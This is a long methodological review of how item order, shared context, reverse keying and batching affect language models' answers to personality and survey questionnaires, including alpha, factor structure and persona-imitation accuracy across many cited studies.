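In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer questions about media use as a range of fictional Korean adults. Each prompt contained a persona and all 36 items, always in the same order, and the model returned its answers in one response.

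For the order test, they gave the questionnaire to 1,141 personas three times in the same fixed order and once in a random order, with a different random order for each persona. The three fixed passes show how much the results vary by chance. The table gives the estimated percentage of people using each service, next to the estimate from a large Korean survey:

| Service | Fixed order (first pass) | Random order | Korean survey |
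|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 41.1 | 46.9 | 13.8 |
| Video streaming | 64.1 | 62.7 | 89.2 |
| YouTube | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| Short-form video | 33.4 | 60.1 | 69.8 |
| Social networks | 49.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| Messaging | 98.2 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| Metaverse | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Paid subscriptions | 40.1 | 49.8 | 22.9 |

Five of the eight percentages changed significantly. The changes for generative AI, short-form video, social networks and subscriptions were also larger than any difference between two fixed passes, which never exceeded 2.8 points. For short-form video, 32 per cent of personas gave a different answer in the random order, compared with 14 per cent between two fixed passes.

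In the fixed order, the question about short-form video came directly after the ones about streaming and YouTube. Kim and Cho suggest that this placement may partly explain the low estimate. The item also described short-form video as a kind of streaming service, and in a separate experiment the model's answers were sensitive to this description. The researchers didn't test whether the wording increased the effect of the item's placement.

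Random order reduced the average error across the eight services from 16.8 to 14.8 points, but short-form video accounts for all of the improvement. The average error across the other seven rose by about 1.5 points. Randomising the order prevented one item from always following the same neighbours but didn't make the model's answers more accurate in general.

The questionnaire also contained attitude items rated from 1 to 5, which are closer to personality items. Scores on these scales rose by 0.05 to 0.30 points when the items were in random order. These shifts are smaller than the one for short-form video, but the largest could still matter when comparing a model with a human average.

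### Swapping two questions

The simplest test of order uses two questions. Kang begins with a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When the question about Clinton came first, 50 per cent said yes for Clinton and 60 per cent for Gore. When the question about Gore came first, 57 per cent said yes for Clinton and 68 per cent for Gore. Gore's lead was 18 points when comparing the answers each man got when asked about first, but only 3 points when comparing the answers each got when asked about second.

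One quantity hardly changed. The share of people who gave different answers to the two questions was 22.1 per cent in one order and 22.5 per cent in the other. Earlier researchers had found the same approximate regularity in 72 sets of human data. It's called the QQ equality, for "quantum question", because they derived it from a model that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory. The equality itself needs only ordinary probabilities:

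q = P(answers differ | A first) − P(answers differ | B first) = 0.

A simple form of carryover also satisfies it. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question as if it stood alone. The answers can differ only when the respondent doesn't repeat, so

P(answers differ) = (1 − r) × [P(A yes) × P(B no) + P(A no) × P(B yes)],

which is the same in either order. With r = 0.25 and the first-position figures from the poll, Gore would fall from 68 to 63.5 per cent in second position and Clinton would rise from 50 to 54.5. The answers would differ in 37.5 per cent of cases in both orders. Passing the QQ test doesn't show that a respondent is free of carryover. Violations can be more informative, since the equality generally fails if a respondent is more likely to repeat a Yes than a No.

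Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model, on 18 pairs of questions in both orders. He inserted each possible first answer into the conversation and calculated the probability of each second answer. The model satisfied the equality to within 0.02 on five pairs and violated it on the other 13. On 14 pairs, changing the order shifted the probabilities of answering Yes to the two questions by more than 30 percentage points combined.

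However, most of the model's answers were nearly certain. On 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half the measured probabilities were above 99 per cent for one answer. Order therefore affected answers mostly by flipping a firm Yes to a firm No, whereas in a human survey it changes some people's answers but not others'. Kang also prompted the model to answer as a survey respondent, but seven of the eight pairs tested this way still had near-certain answers.

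The answer labels also mattered. For 13 pairs, the model had to answer A or B, and Kang tested both assignments of letters to answers. For four of these pairs, swapping the letters changed whether the model's answers satisfied the equality. An apparent order effect may partly reflect a tendency to choose one letter.

For one pair of questions, the model's two answers always agreed, but the order changed how often they were Yes. Averaged over both letter assignments, the model answered Yes to both questions 39 per cent of the time in one order and No to both the rest of the time. In the other order, it always answered No to both. Because the two answers never differed, the pair satisfied the equality despite the large order effect. Two extraversion items could also agree in every run while their order affected how outgoing the model appeared.

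### Why do some studies find almost no order effect?

The experiments seem to disagree about how much order matters, but they used different forms and measured different things:

| Study | Form | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salecha and colleagues | Batches of up to 20 | Original order and two kinds of shuffle | The shift in average trait scores barely changed |
| Sandhan and colleagues | Sequential | Random, grouped and rotating orders | Trait scores steady in two GPT models, not in Gemini-1.5-Flash or Llama-3.1-8B |
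| Tosato and colleagues | Sequential | 250 random orders | Item standard deviations above 0.3 even in the largest models |
| Kim and Cho | Whole-inventory | Fixed against random order | Five of eight percentages changed, one by 26.7 points |
| Kang | Sequential, two questions | Each pair in both orders | Large shifts on most pairs |

Averaging hides much of the variation between item orders. If a trait score has a standard deviation of 0.4 across random orders, the average of 30 runs, each in its own order, has a standard error of only 0.4 / √30 = 0.07. Two such averages will usually be close, even though any single run could be far from the mean. Salecha and colleagues compared averages over 30 trials to look for changes in a shift of about 0.8 points, while Tosato and colleagues measured the variation between runs, so both results can be correct.

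The agreement rates in CAPE are also compatible with PERSIST, because CAPE compared three runs that used the same item order. A model can give nearly identical answers each time it takes a questionnaire in one order and still give different answers when the order changes.

The amount of shared context also differed. In a batch of 20, each item shares its prompt with 19 others, while in a sequential run of 71, each question follows an average of 35 answered items. This may help explain why Salecha and colleagues found so little effect. But Gemini 3.5 Flash was sensitive to order with 36 items in one prompt, so batching alone doesn't prevent order effects. None of these studies compared order effects in batches and running conversations using the same model and items.

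Model size explains some of the disagreement. Most of the models in PERSIST had fewer than 50 billion parameters, and smaller models were more sensitive to order. Llama-3.1-8B, whose trait scores changed considerably in CAPE, fits this pattern.

Finally, some answers are so close to one end of the scale that a change of order can hardly move them. If a model rates an item either 4 or 5 and its average is 4.95, the standard deviation is only about 0.22. In the Korean survey, every persona that used streaming also reported using YouTube, whatever the order, so that question couldn't reveal an order effect too weak to overcome the model's certainty. People's average self-ratings also barely moved in the experiments on item context, but a ceiling is a less likely explanation there, because human averages usually lie well inside the scale and have room to move in either direction.

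## Why do the items of a trait agree better when they share a context?

A chance rating near the start of a run can influence many later ones, which gives all the ratings in that run something in common. This can raise Cronbach's alpha, a statistic psychologists use to check whether the items of a trait belong together. A high alpha in people suggests that the items measure some real difference between respondents, but in a language model it may only mean that the answers within each run influenced one another.

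### How to calculate alpha

Alpha measures internal consistency, meaning how strongly the items of one trait vary together across respondents. If a trait has k items and every pair of them correlates at r after the flip, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In real data, correlations differ from pair to pair, so researchers often use their mean as r. Alpha is 0 when the items are unrelated, 1 when every correlation is 1, and negative when the mean correlation is negative. Researchers commonly accept values of 0.7 or more.

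Longer questionnaires get higher alphas from the same correlations:

| Mean correlation between items | Alpha with 10 items | Alpha with 60 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

A 300-item Big Five inventory has 60 items per trait, so the items for one trait can reach an alpha of 0.87 even if they have very little in common.

### Who is the respondent?

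A correlation requires respondents who differ. When testing language models, researchers have to decide what counts as a respondent. Some studies use repeated runs of one model, some use one model with many persona prompts, and some use many different models.

What an alpha of 0.9 means depends on whether it is calculated across runs, persona prompts or models. Across runs, it means that when one rating is high by chance, the trait's other ratings tend to be high too. Across persona prompts, it means each description shifts the ratings of a trait's items in the same direction. Across models, it means the models differ in something that affects all the items, which could be the trait or a habit such as choosing high numbers.

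In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) asked whether a model is more like a population, from which each run draws a new person, or like one individual. If it is like an individual, repeated runs can't validate a questionnaire, because validation requires more than one person. They treated each model as a population but left the question open.

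Many models barely vary without a persona. When Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, the models gave most items the same rating every time. Alpha is undefined for a model that always gives the same answers, because there is no variation to correlate, so it is a poor measure of how steady a model is. The CAPE experiments instead measured whether an item gets the same score twice, and models mostly repeated their answers more reliably when they could see their earlier ones. This kind of consistency can improve while alpha falls.

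### High alpha without a lasting trait

Suppose a model rates ten extraversion items in one conversation. In each run it settles at random on some level of outgoingness, S, which colours all ten answers. Each answer also contains its own independent noise, e. Ignoring the rounding to whole numbers, the rating of item i is

xᵢ = 3 + S + eᵢ.

Let S and the noise have the same variance, say 0.25. Any two items share S, which accounts for half of each item's variance, so they correlate at 0.5 across runs. Alpha is then

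10 × 0.5 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 5 / 5.5 = 0.91.

A psychologist would be pleased with that value. But the model draws a new S for every run, so its extraversion score in one run doesn't predict its score in the next. If a researcher gave the questionnaire twice, the correlation between the first scores and the second would be 0.

Now suppose the researcher asks each item in a fresh context. The calls share only the instruction, so the model draws a new S for every item. The ratings no longer correlate, and alpha is 0. The model's average rating and the variance of each rating do not change.

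Although the form with a shared S has an excellent alpha, its trait scores vary more than twice as much from run to run as those from separate draws. With a shared S, averaging ten items removes most of the noise but none of S, so the score has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.025) = 0.52 across runs. With separate draws, averaging reduces both, and the standard deviation is √(0.5 / 10) = 0.22.

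Psychologists can retest a person weeks later to see whether a high alpha reflects something that lasts. Separate runs of a model have no such continuity unless something in the prompt or the model makes them similar. The example also violates local independence, because the ten ratings move together even though the model has no lasting trait that varies.

### The same number down the list

A model can also tend toward certain numbers throughout a run, regardless of the items' content. Suppose that in each run it shifts all its ratings up or down by the same random amount B, which has the same variance as the noise. If all ten items are normally keyed, their ratings correlate at 0.5 and alpha is again 0.91.

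Reverse-keyed items expose this. If five of the ten are reverse-keyed, the flip turns a high B into high scores on five items and low scores on the other five. Items with the same keying still correlate at 0.5, while those with opposite keying correlate at −0.5. Among the 45 possible pairs, 20 have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying, so the mean correlation is

(20 × 0.5 − 25 × 0.5) / 45 = −0.056,

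which gives an alpha of −1.11. A model that settles on a level of outgoingness would agree with one kind of item and disagree with the other, so its alpha would stay at 0.91.

| What the ten ratings in a run share | All items normally keyed | Half the items reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|
| A level of the trait | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| A preference for high or low numbers | 0.91 | −1.11 |
| Nothing, as in isolated calls with the same prompt | 0 | 0 |

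A high alpha on a questionnaire with balanced keying therefore rules out simple repetition as the main cause, but it doesn't show that the trait lasts beyond the run.

A model can agree with nearly everything without changing its alpha, as long as it does so equally in every run. Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They reversed the ratings of the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their mean from that of the normally keyed items. The average difference was close to 0 among about a million people, 0.6 points for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whose answers described someone both introverted and extraverted. A constant difference like this distorts trait scores when a trait has more items keyed one way than the other, but only a difference that varies between respondents can make items correlate.

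### The same personas with and without earlier answers

Sühr and colleagues also compared giving items in isolation with giving them in sequence, using the same models, items and personas. They gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 to Llama 2 70B and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each answering as 100 personas. Each persona was a few statements, such as "I am a vegan" and "I practice yoga daily".

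Alpha, averaged over the five traits, was higher in sequence for all three models. Each trait has 12 items, so the formula can convert these averages into rough correlations between items:

| Respondents | Alpha, isolated | Alpha, sequential | Correlation, isolated | Correlation, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 personas | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5, 100 personas | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
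| GPT-4, 100 personas | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| People | 0.87 | – | 0.36 | – |

The correlations between items show the difference between models more clearly than alpha does. Llama 2's answers to the items became much more strongly correlated when it could see its earlier answers, while the correlations for the two GPT models changed little. GPT-4's alpha was already higher than the human alpha when it was given each item separately.

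This appears to be the only published comparison of alpha between forms with all else equal. It covers three models from 2023, none of which was given the whole inventory at once. The gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also small enough that they might not appear with another set of personas.

Llama 2's high alpha is hard to reconcile with its other results. Half the items on each trait of the Big Five Inventory-2 are reverse-keyed, so their ratings should move in the opposite direction to those of normal items until they are flipped. But when Sühr and colleagues looked for groups of items that moved together, Llama 2's normal and reverse-keyed items didn't separate. A model that answers like this should have a low or negative alpha after the flip. The article describes flipping ratings for the 50-item questionnaire but doesn't mention it for these alphas. If the researchers calculated them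 from unflipped ratings, the rise from 0.85 to 0.94 would show that Llama 2 repeated itself more in a running conversation. That explanation fits GPT-4 less well, since its normal and reverse-keyed items did separate to some extent.

### One planted answer

In another condition, Sühr and colleagues used no personas. They set the model's answer to the first item to one of the five options and let it answer the other 59 in sequence, collecting 100 questionnaires per model. They deliberately varied only that first answer, so this condition is close to the invented example in which a run settles on a random level.

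The average alpha was 0.96 for Llama 2, 0.67 for GPT-3.5 and 0.65 for GPT-4, although these runs had not been given different personalities. For GPT-3.5, one planted answer therefore produced nearly the same alpha as 100 different personas.

Most of the GPT models' ratings had not varied without a planted answer, even at a temperature of 1. After planting an answer, the researchers had to exclude only two items for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4 because their ratings never changed. The single planted answer had apparently affected ratings across almost the whole questionnaire.

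The effect also spread across traits. The Big Five Inventory-2 begins with an extraversion item, "Is outgoing, sociable". Llama 2's alpha averaged 0.96 over the five traits, and alpha cannot exceed 1, so no trait's alpha was below 0.80. Its answer about being outgoing must therefore have affected how closely its answers agreed within other traits, such as those covering worrying and tidiness. The doubt about the flip applies here too, since Llama 2 could have carried a preferred number from one trait to the next.

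These values are probably less precise than 100 independent questionnaires would make them. The general description of the method gives a temperature of 0 for the GPT models. If that also applied here, the five possible first answers would produce little more than five different sets of answers, each repeated about 20 times.

### Agreement without any carryover

Isolated items can still agree closely if the respondents have different prompts. The strongest evidence comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). They gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five inventory and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. They presented each item in isolation and took the most probable answer as the rating.

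They created variation by changing the text around the items. They combined 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. Each of the 1,250 combinations (50 × 5 × 5) counted as a respondent. Each item was in a separate prompt, but all of a respondent's items had the same text around them.

On the 300-item inventory, the two 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM models, which were trained to follow instructions, had average reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s on alpha and two related measures. PaLM 62B, which is the same size but lacked that training, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67. Similarly, the chat versions of Llama 2 were reliable but the base versions were not. A shared description therefore makes items agree only if the model uses it when rating each one.

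A standard identity shows how the two sources of agreement fit together. For a prompt c and the ratings x₁ and x₂ of two items,

Cov(x₁, x₂) = Cov(E[x₁ | c], E[x₂ | c]) + E[Cov(x₁, x₂ | c)].

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two ratings tend to rise and fall together, and E is an average. The first term on the right comes from differences between prompts. It is positive if, for example, one persona's average ratings are high on both items and another's are low on both. The second term comes from ratings that vary together when the prompt stays the same, as in the example with S. When items are given in isolation, the second term is 0, so all the agreement that Serapio-García and colleagues found comes from the first.

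In a running conversation, carryover can add to both terms by spreading chance variations from one answer to the next and by amplifying differences between personas. If a persona's description raises the first extraversion rating from 4 to 5, the model may answer the next item partly from the description and partly from that 5. This amplification works even at temperature 0, and it could explain why alpha rose for the personas of Sühr and colleagues when the items were given in sequence.

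The inventory is so long that its reliability can be high even when its items agree only weakly. With 60 items per trait, an alpha of 0.95 needs a mean correlation of only 0.24. On the Big Five Inventory-2, which has 12 items per trait, the same correlation would give an alpha of 0.79. If GPT-3.5's items given one at a time had the correlation of 0.16 found with the shorter test, 60 of them would give an alpha of 0.92. Sühr and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why their values were lower than those for the PaLM models. Their test was shorter, and PaLM may simulate human personalities better.

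A preference for high numbers is unlikely to explain the reliable models' results, because the inventory has a fairly even mix of normal and reverse-keyed items. A tendency to give flattering answers might explain part of the results. If some descriptions or instructions lead a model to present itself more favourably, all the items of a trait will shift together once the reverse-keyed scores are flipped, and the other traits will shift too.

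The correlations between the two questionnaires make this plausible. In GPT-4o, scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average, and scores for different traits correlated at about 0.42, ignoring signs. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average for different traits was 0.56. So the traits overlapped considerably, even though Serapio-García and colleagues could tell them apart in the better models.

### When different models are the respondents

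Meyer and colleagues treated each of their 56 models as one respondent. Because the items were isolated, carryover can't explain why the ratings of one model resemble each other. They describe a rating as a combination of the trait, a general preference for one end of the scale, and noise:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the trait level of respondent i, and bᵢ is that respondent's preference for high or low numbers. The keying kⱼ is 1 for a normal item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A higher trait level raises the answers to normal items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed ones, while the preference shifts both in the same direction.

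They calculated each respondent's mean rating on the normal items and on the reverse-keyed items, without reversing any ratings, and correlated the two means. Differences in the trait make this correlation negative, while differences in how much respondents prefer high or low numbers make it positive.

In a sample of 20,993 people the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Among the models it was between +0.61 and +0.81. Under this description, the preference accounts for a share (1 + ρ) / 2 of the differences between respondents, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, that share is 84 per cent among the models and 9 per cent among the people.

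Meyer and colleagues then compared 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk. On tests with no or almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced tests, the items' mean correlation fell to around 0 and some alphas were negative, one as low as −0.52. The larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less the models' items agreed, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people.

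The researchers repeated the test on the open-weight models with the earlier items in the context, with the answer options reversed, and with a different way of extracting the ratings. The relationship remained strong in every combination, at −0.83 or lower. Shared context therefore neither caused nor removed this artefact. The article's main results include this relationship but not how much each form raised or lowered the alphas.

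Retesting wouldn't expose the problem either, because each model's tendency to choose high or low numbers was fairly stable within a type of test. In the invented example, a second run would show that S doesn't last. But a model that always tends to choose high numbers would get similar scores in both runs, and a researcher using only normally keyed items could mistake this tendency for a personality.

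Larger open-weight models favored one end of the scale only slightly less than smaller ones did. The ten proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude models available in spring 2026, did so less than the open-weight models but more than the average person. Ten models are too few to show whether their remaining differences come mainly from traits.

Differences between models can be consistent and repeatable when the items are written for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire with five factors that don't match the Big Five, including responsiveness, a broad "good assistant" factor. The alphas were 0.93 to 0.97, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more, so a model's level wasn't changing at random between runs. But the consistency didn't extend beyond one type of item. Model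 rankings from scenario items and from direct self-descriptions meant to measure the same things correlated at −0.07 on average.

### Do the five traits appear?

Alpha is calculated for one trait at a time, so all five scales could have a high alpha and still measure the same thing. Factor analysis tests this by looking for groups of items that vary together. When people answer a Big Five questionnaire, the items usually form five groups that roughly match the traits.

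Sühr and colleagues didn't find those five groups in any of their models, with or without the earlier answers in the context. They also used the comparative fit index to measure how well a five-trait pattern reproduced the correlations between items. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Showing the earlier answers raised the index from 0.29 to 0.32 for Llama 2, from 0.24 to 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.53 to 0.58 for GPT-4. For people answering a different Big Five questionnaire, the index was 0.71. On another measure of fit, where lower is better, Llama 2 worsened from 0.20 to 0.39. Its items agreed much better in sequence, but the five-trait pattern did not clearly describe them any better.

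Because of this poor fit, Sühr and colleagues argue that their alphas can't count as evidence of reliability. Alpha assumes that a single trait accounts for what its items have in common, a strict standard that people don't meet on this questionnaire either. When the researchers tested one trait at a time, the fit index was 0.79 for people, 0.74 for GPT-4 with isolated items and 0.78 for GPT-4 in sequence. When they divided each trait into its three intended parts, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion, the index rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.50 for GPT-4 with isolated items and 0.55 in sequence.

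Peereboom and colleagues put all the items in one prompt. It contained the 60 items of a HEXACO questionnaire, which measures six traits, and 42 items about dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They collected 401 responses from each of three models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and answers from 365 people.

Every run of a model used the same prompt, without a persona. So correlations between items had to come from carryover or from the temperature, which the researchers drew at random for each run. They also collected 401 responses at each of ten fixed temperatures. Within each of those sets, only carryover could make items correlate beyond chance, and the ratings still didn't form sensible groups.

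In the main sample, the first group in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. The ratings moved together according to how the items were keyed, far more than by trait. GPT-4 also had two small groups that made sense, with a few items each from honesty-humility and emotionality. The people's answers mostly followed the expected pattern. GPT-4 Turbo gave some items the same rating in every run, so its ratings could not be analyzed this way.

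Averaging the ratings into trait scores would have hidden much of this. Honest and humble people tend to score low on dark traits, and in the human sample the correlations between honesty-humility and the dark traits ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. The correlations for GPT-4 were weaker but also negative, at −0.22 to −0.24, so a researcher looking only at trait scores might have concluded that the questionnaires worked. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlations were about +0.4 for all four dark traits, meaning that runs with higher honesty-humility scores also tended to have higher dark trait scores.

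Using more models as respondents doesn't recover the five traits either. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They first compared five questionnaires and found that items adapted for language models could cover the traits adequately, but the original human items didn't. Even so, four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

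| Study | Respondents | Form of administration | Did the expected traits appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 personas for each of three models | Isolated and sequential | In neither form |
| Peereboom and colleagues | About 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | Whole-inventory, two questionnaires in one prompt | No, one group was mostly reverse-keyed items |
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models | Not stated in the abstract | No, four of the five merged |

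Alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and safe, may partly explain the merging. Zierahn and colleagues found that models' scores shifted towards socially desirable traits after this training. If some models have had more of it than others, they will differ in several desirable traits at once, and those traits will correlate. Differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores, so even a small general tendency of this kind could account for most of those differences.

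## Which form comes closer to an outside standard?

Close agreement among a model's answers can't show which form is more accurate, since answers in the same run may agree only because they influenced one another. Suppose a model answers four extraversion items as a real person whose extraversion score is 2.5. When it sees the items one at a time, its ratings after reverse-scoring are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5 and match the person's score. When it sees all four together, its ratings are 4, 4, 4 and 4. These agree perfectly, but their average of 4.0 is 1.5 points too high.

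A researcher needs something outside the questionnaire to compare the scores with. If the model is imitating a particular person, the researcher can use that person's real scores. If the model is describing itself, the natural standard is its own behaviour, such as how it answers users' everyday questions. GPT-4 rated itself almost a point more conscientious when it received items in batches of 20 than when it received them one at a time, but neither score shows how carefully it worked.

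The form that works better for imitation may not work better for self-description. A model that imitates someone has facts about that person in its prompt. Seeing the whole questionnaire could help it interpret those facts consistently, or it could let an early misreading affect every later answer. A model describing itself has no such facts to go back to, so its early answers may have more influence on the later ones.

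Two experiments from earlier sections compared models' imitations with an outside standard. Keeping earlier answers in the context brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only slightly closer to human ratings of fictional characters. The form made almost no difference to how well Llama-3.3-70B guessed the feelings of individual US voters. Three more studies vary the form and include questionnaire results from real people.

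### Answering as particular Facebook users

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had models complete the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 as each of 125 Facebook users. The users had shared their Big Five scores and written at least 25 posts each, with an average of 867 words per person. Each prompt contained one user's posts, told the model to answer as their author, and included either all 60 items or just one. The models were GPT-4 and three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

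The researchers measured the average distance between the model's trait score and the user's real one, in points on the five-point scale. They also ran both forms without any posts, asking the model to answer about itself. As a baseline, they drew random scores from the score distribution of a sample of more than 130,000 people.

These are some of the errors they report:

| Model and trait | Form | Without posts | With posts | Random draws | Guessing the average |
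|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, openness | Isolated | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, openness | Isolated | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4, agreeableness | Isolated | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Llama, agreeableness | Whole-inventory | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, neuroticism | Whole-inventory | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Mistral, extraversion | Whole-inventory | 1.32 | 0.88 | – | 0.68 |

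The last column, added here for comparison, is an estimate of the error from guessing the average score of these 125 users for each user. That error is about 0.8 standard deviations if the scores follow a normal distribution.

These figures don't include the same model and trait in both forms, so they don't measure how much the forms differ. Di Cursi and colleagues present all the errors in charts and don't name either form as more accurate overall. They find that the posts helped most in the whole-inventory form, but this was largely because some models did so badly without them. Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68 when it received the posts, which was still only a little better than random draws.

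Without a user's posts, a model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answers for every user, so its error depends only on how close its usual self-description happens to be to the users' scores. Gemma's openness error was slightly lower without the posts than with them, so a low error in either form doesn't mean the model's answers reflect anything about the person.

When the models were given users' posts, none of their errors was clearly lower than the estimated error from guessing the average. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since they weren't told the average. Still, they seem to have inferred little about the users' personalities from the posts. That makes the experiment a weak test of the two forms, because neither can do much better than the other when there is little information to use.

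The errors also depended on the user's trait level. With isolated items, GPT-4's error on openness was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Rating almost everyone as very open would produce this pattern. It would also make GPT-4 look accurate on average, because the users' median openness score was 4.25. When given the whole inventory and users' posts, GPT-4 did best on agreeableness, where its answers were more accurate than those it gave without posts, especially for the least agreeable quarter. Across the models, errors tended to be larger for people with unusually low or high scores.

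The prompts also differed, since only the one for single items included an instruction to treat the posts as the truth about the model itself. A difference in accuracy could therefore come from that instruction rather than from the number of items in the prompt.

The researchers also tested the models with the user's actual Big Five scores in place of the posts. GPT-4 then beat the random draws at all three trait levels for extraversion and neuroticism, while the other models did so less consistently. This setup would have allowed a better comparison of the two forms, because the prompt contained everything the model needed. But the researchers ran it only with the whole questionnaire in one prompt, because they had split the items mainly to keep prompts with long texts manageable.

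### Predicting nine other questionnaires

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, found no difference between giving a model many items together and one at a time. They used data from 816 people in China who had completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine others, on subjects including stress, anxiety and resilience. They put one person's 20 Big Five answers in the prompt and asked the model to answer the other questionnaires as that person would.

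They tested seven families of models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, but report the comparison of forms only for Gemini 2.5. Like Hsu and colleagues, they calculated the slope relating the model's correlations between scales to the human ones, where 1 means no exaggeration. The slope was 1.42 both in the standard form and when each new item had its own prompt. Shuffling the 20 Big Five answers gave 1.41.

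If seeing its other new answers had made the model answer more consistently, asking for each answer separately should have weakened the correlations and lowered the slope. It didn't, so this kind of carryover probably doesn't explain much of the exaggeration. Hsu and colleagues also asked each new item separately and still found slopes above 1 in larger models, which supports the same conclusion.

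However, the model always had the person's 20 Big Five answers in view, so one more answer of its own may have added very little information about the respondent. A model describing itself has no such answers, so the result doesn't show that its self-description would stay the same if a researcher separated the items.

The slope also doesn't measure accuracy for individuals. If a model rated everyone's stress half a point too high, the correlations would stay the same, as long as no rating hit the end of the scale. Isolation could therefore have changed the errors for individual people without changing the slope.

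A slope closer to 1 isn't necessarily better, because the models that exaggerated the correlations more also predicted people's scores better, in a nearly linear relationship (R² = 0.95). Liu and colleagues suggest that the exaggeration comes from random error in the human answers, an explanation that Hsu and colleagues also considered. For example, if two scales each have a reliability of 0.70, their observed correlation is 0.70 times what it would be without error. A model that reproduced the error-free correlations would then have a slope of 1 / 0.70 = 1.43. The choice of form may therefore depend on whether someone wants correlations like those observed in people, which include the effect of random error, or the best prediction for each person, because the same form might not give both.

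### Splitting 68 items into three or twelve calls

*Plausible but Not Valid* tests the effect of batch size on much newer models, though not with personality items. Its human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees, who answered 68 items about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. A model answered as one of these employees, given details such as age, education, job role and sector.

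For the comparison of forms, five models imitated 30 of the employees. The models received all 68 items in one call, in three calls organised by questionnaire, or in twelve calls with one subscale each. Each of the twelve calls still contained several items, so this doesn't test giving items one at a time.

The researchers compared the scores from the split versions with those from the single call. They used the same kind of effect size (d) as Okada and colleagues, dividing the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes. They ignored the sign of each d and averaged over the 12 subscales:

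| Model | Three calls | Twelve calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The researchers conclude that splitting the questionnaire makes the model less consistent in its persona, and they use the single call for their main results. But the table shows only how far the scores moved from the single-call scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether smaller batches brought them closer to the employees' real answers or further away.

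Some of the movement is also noise. With 100 respondents, repeating the same run gives an average d of about 0.09. This noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 30 respondents it should be around 0.09 × √(100 / 30) = 0.16. Gemini's values of 0.24 and 0.28 are not far above that.

Llama 4 Maverick's d of 1.26 is well above the noise, but a small, uniform change could produce it. If splitting the items raises respondents' scores by an average of 0.10 points, and the standard deviation of those changes is 0.08, d is 1.25. With the same average change and a standard deviation of 0.40, d is only 0.25.

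Comparing each version with the employees' answers would be more useful. The study already has a score for this, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines several kinds of similarity, but 30 respondents are too few to detect a modest difference. Two models ignored the temperature setting, so the researchers unintentionally ran the same set-up six times with each. Across those runs, the score varied by 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for GPT-5.4. The best and worst of all 37 models in the main experiment differed by only about 0.23.

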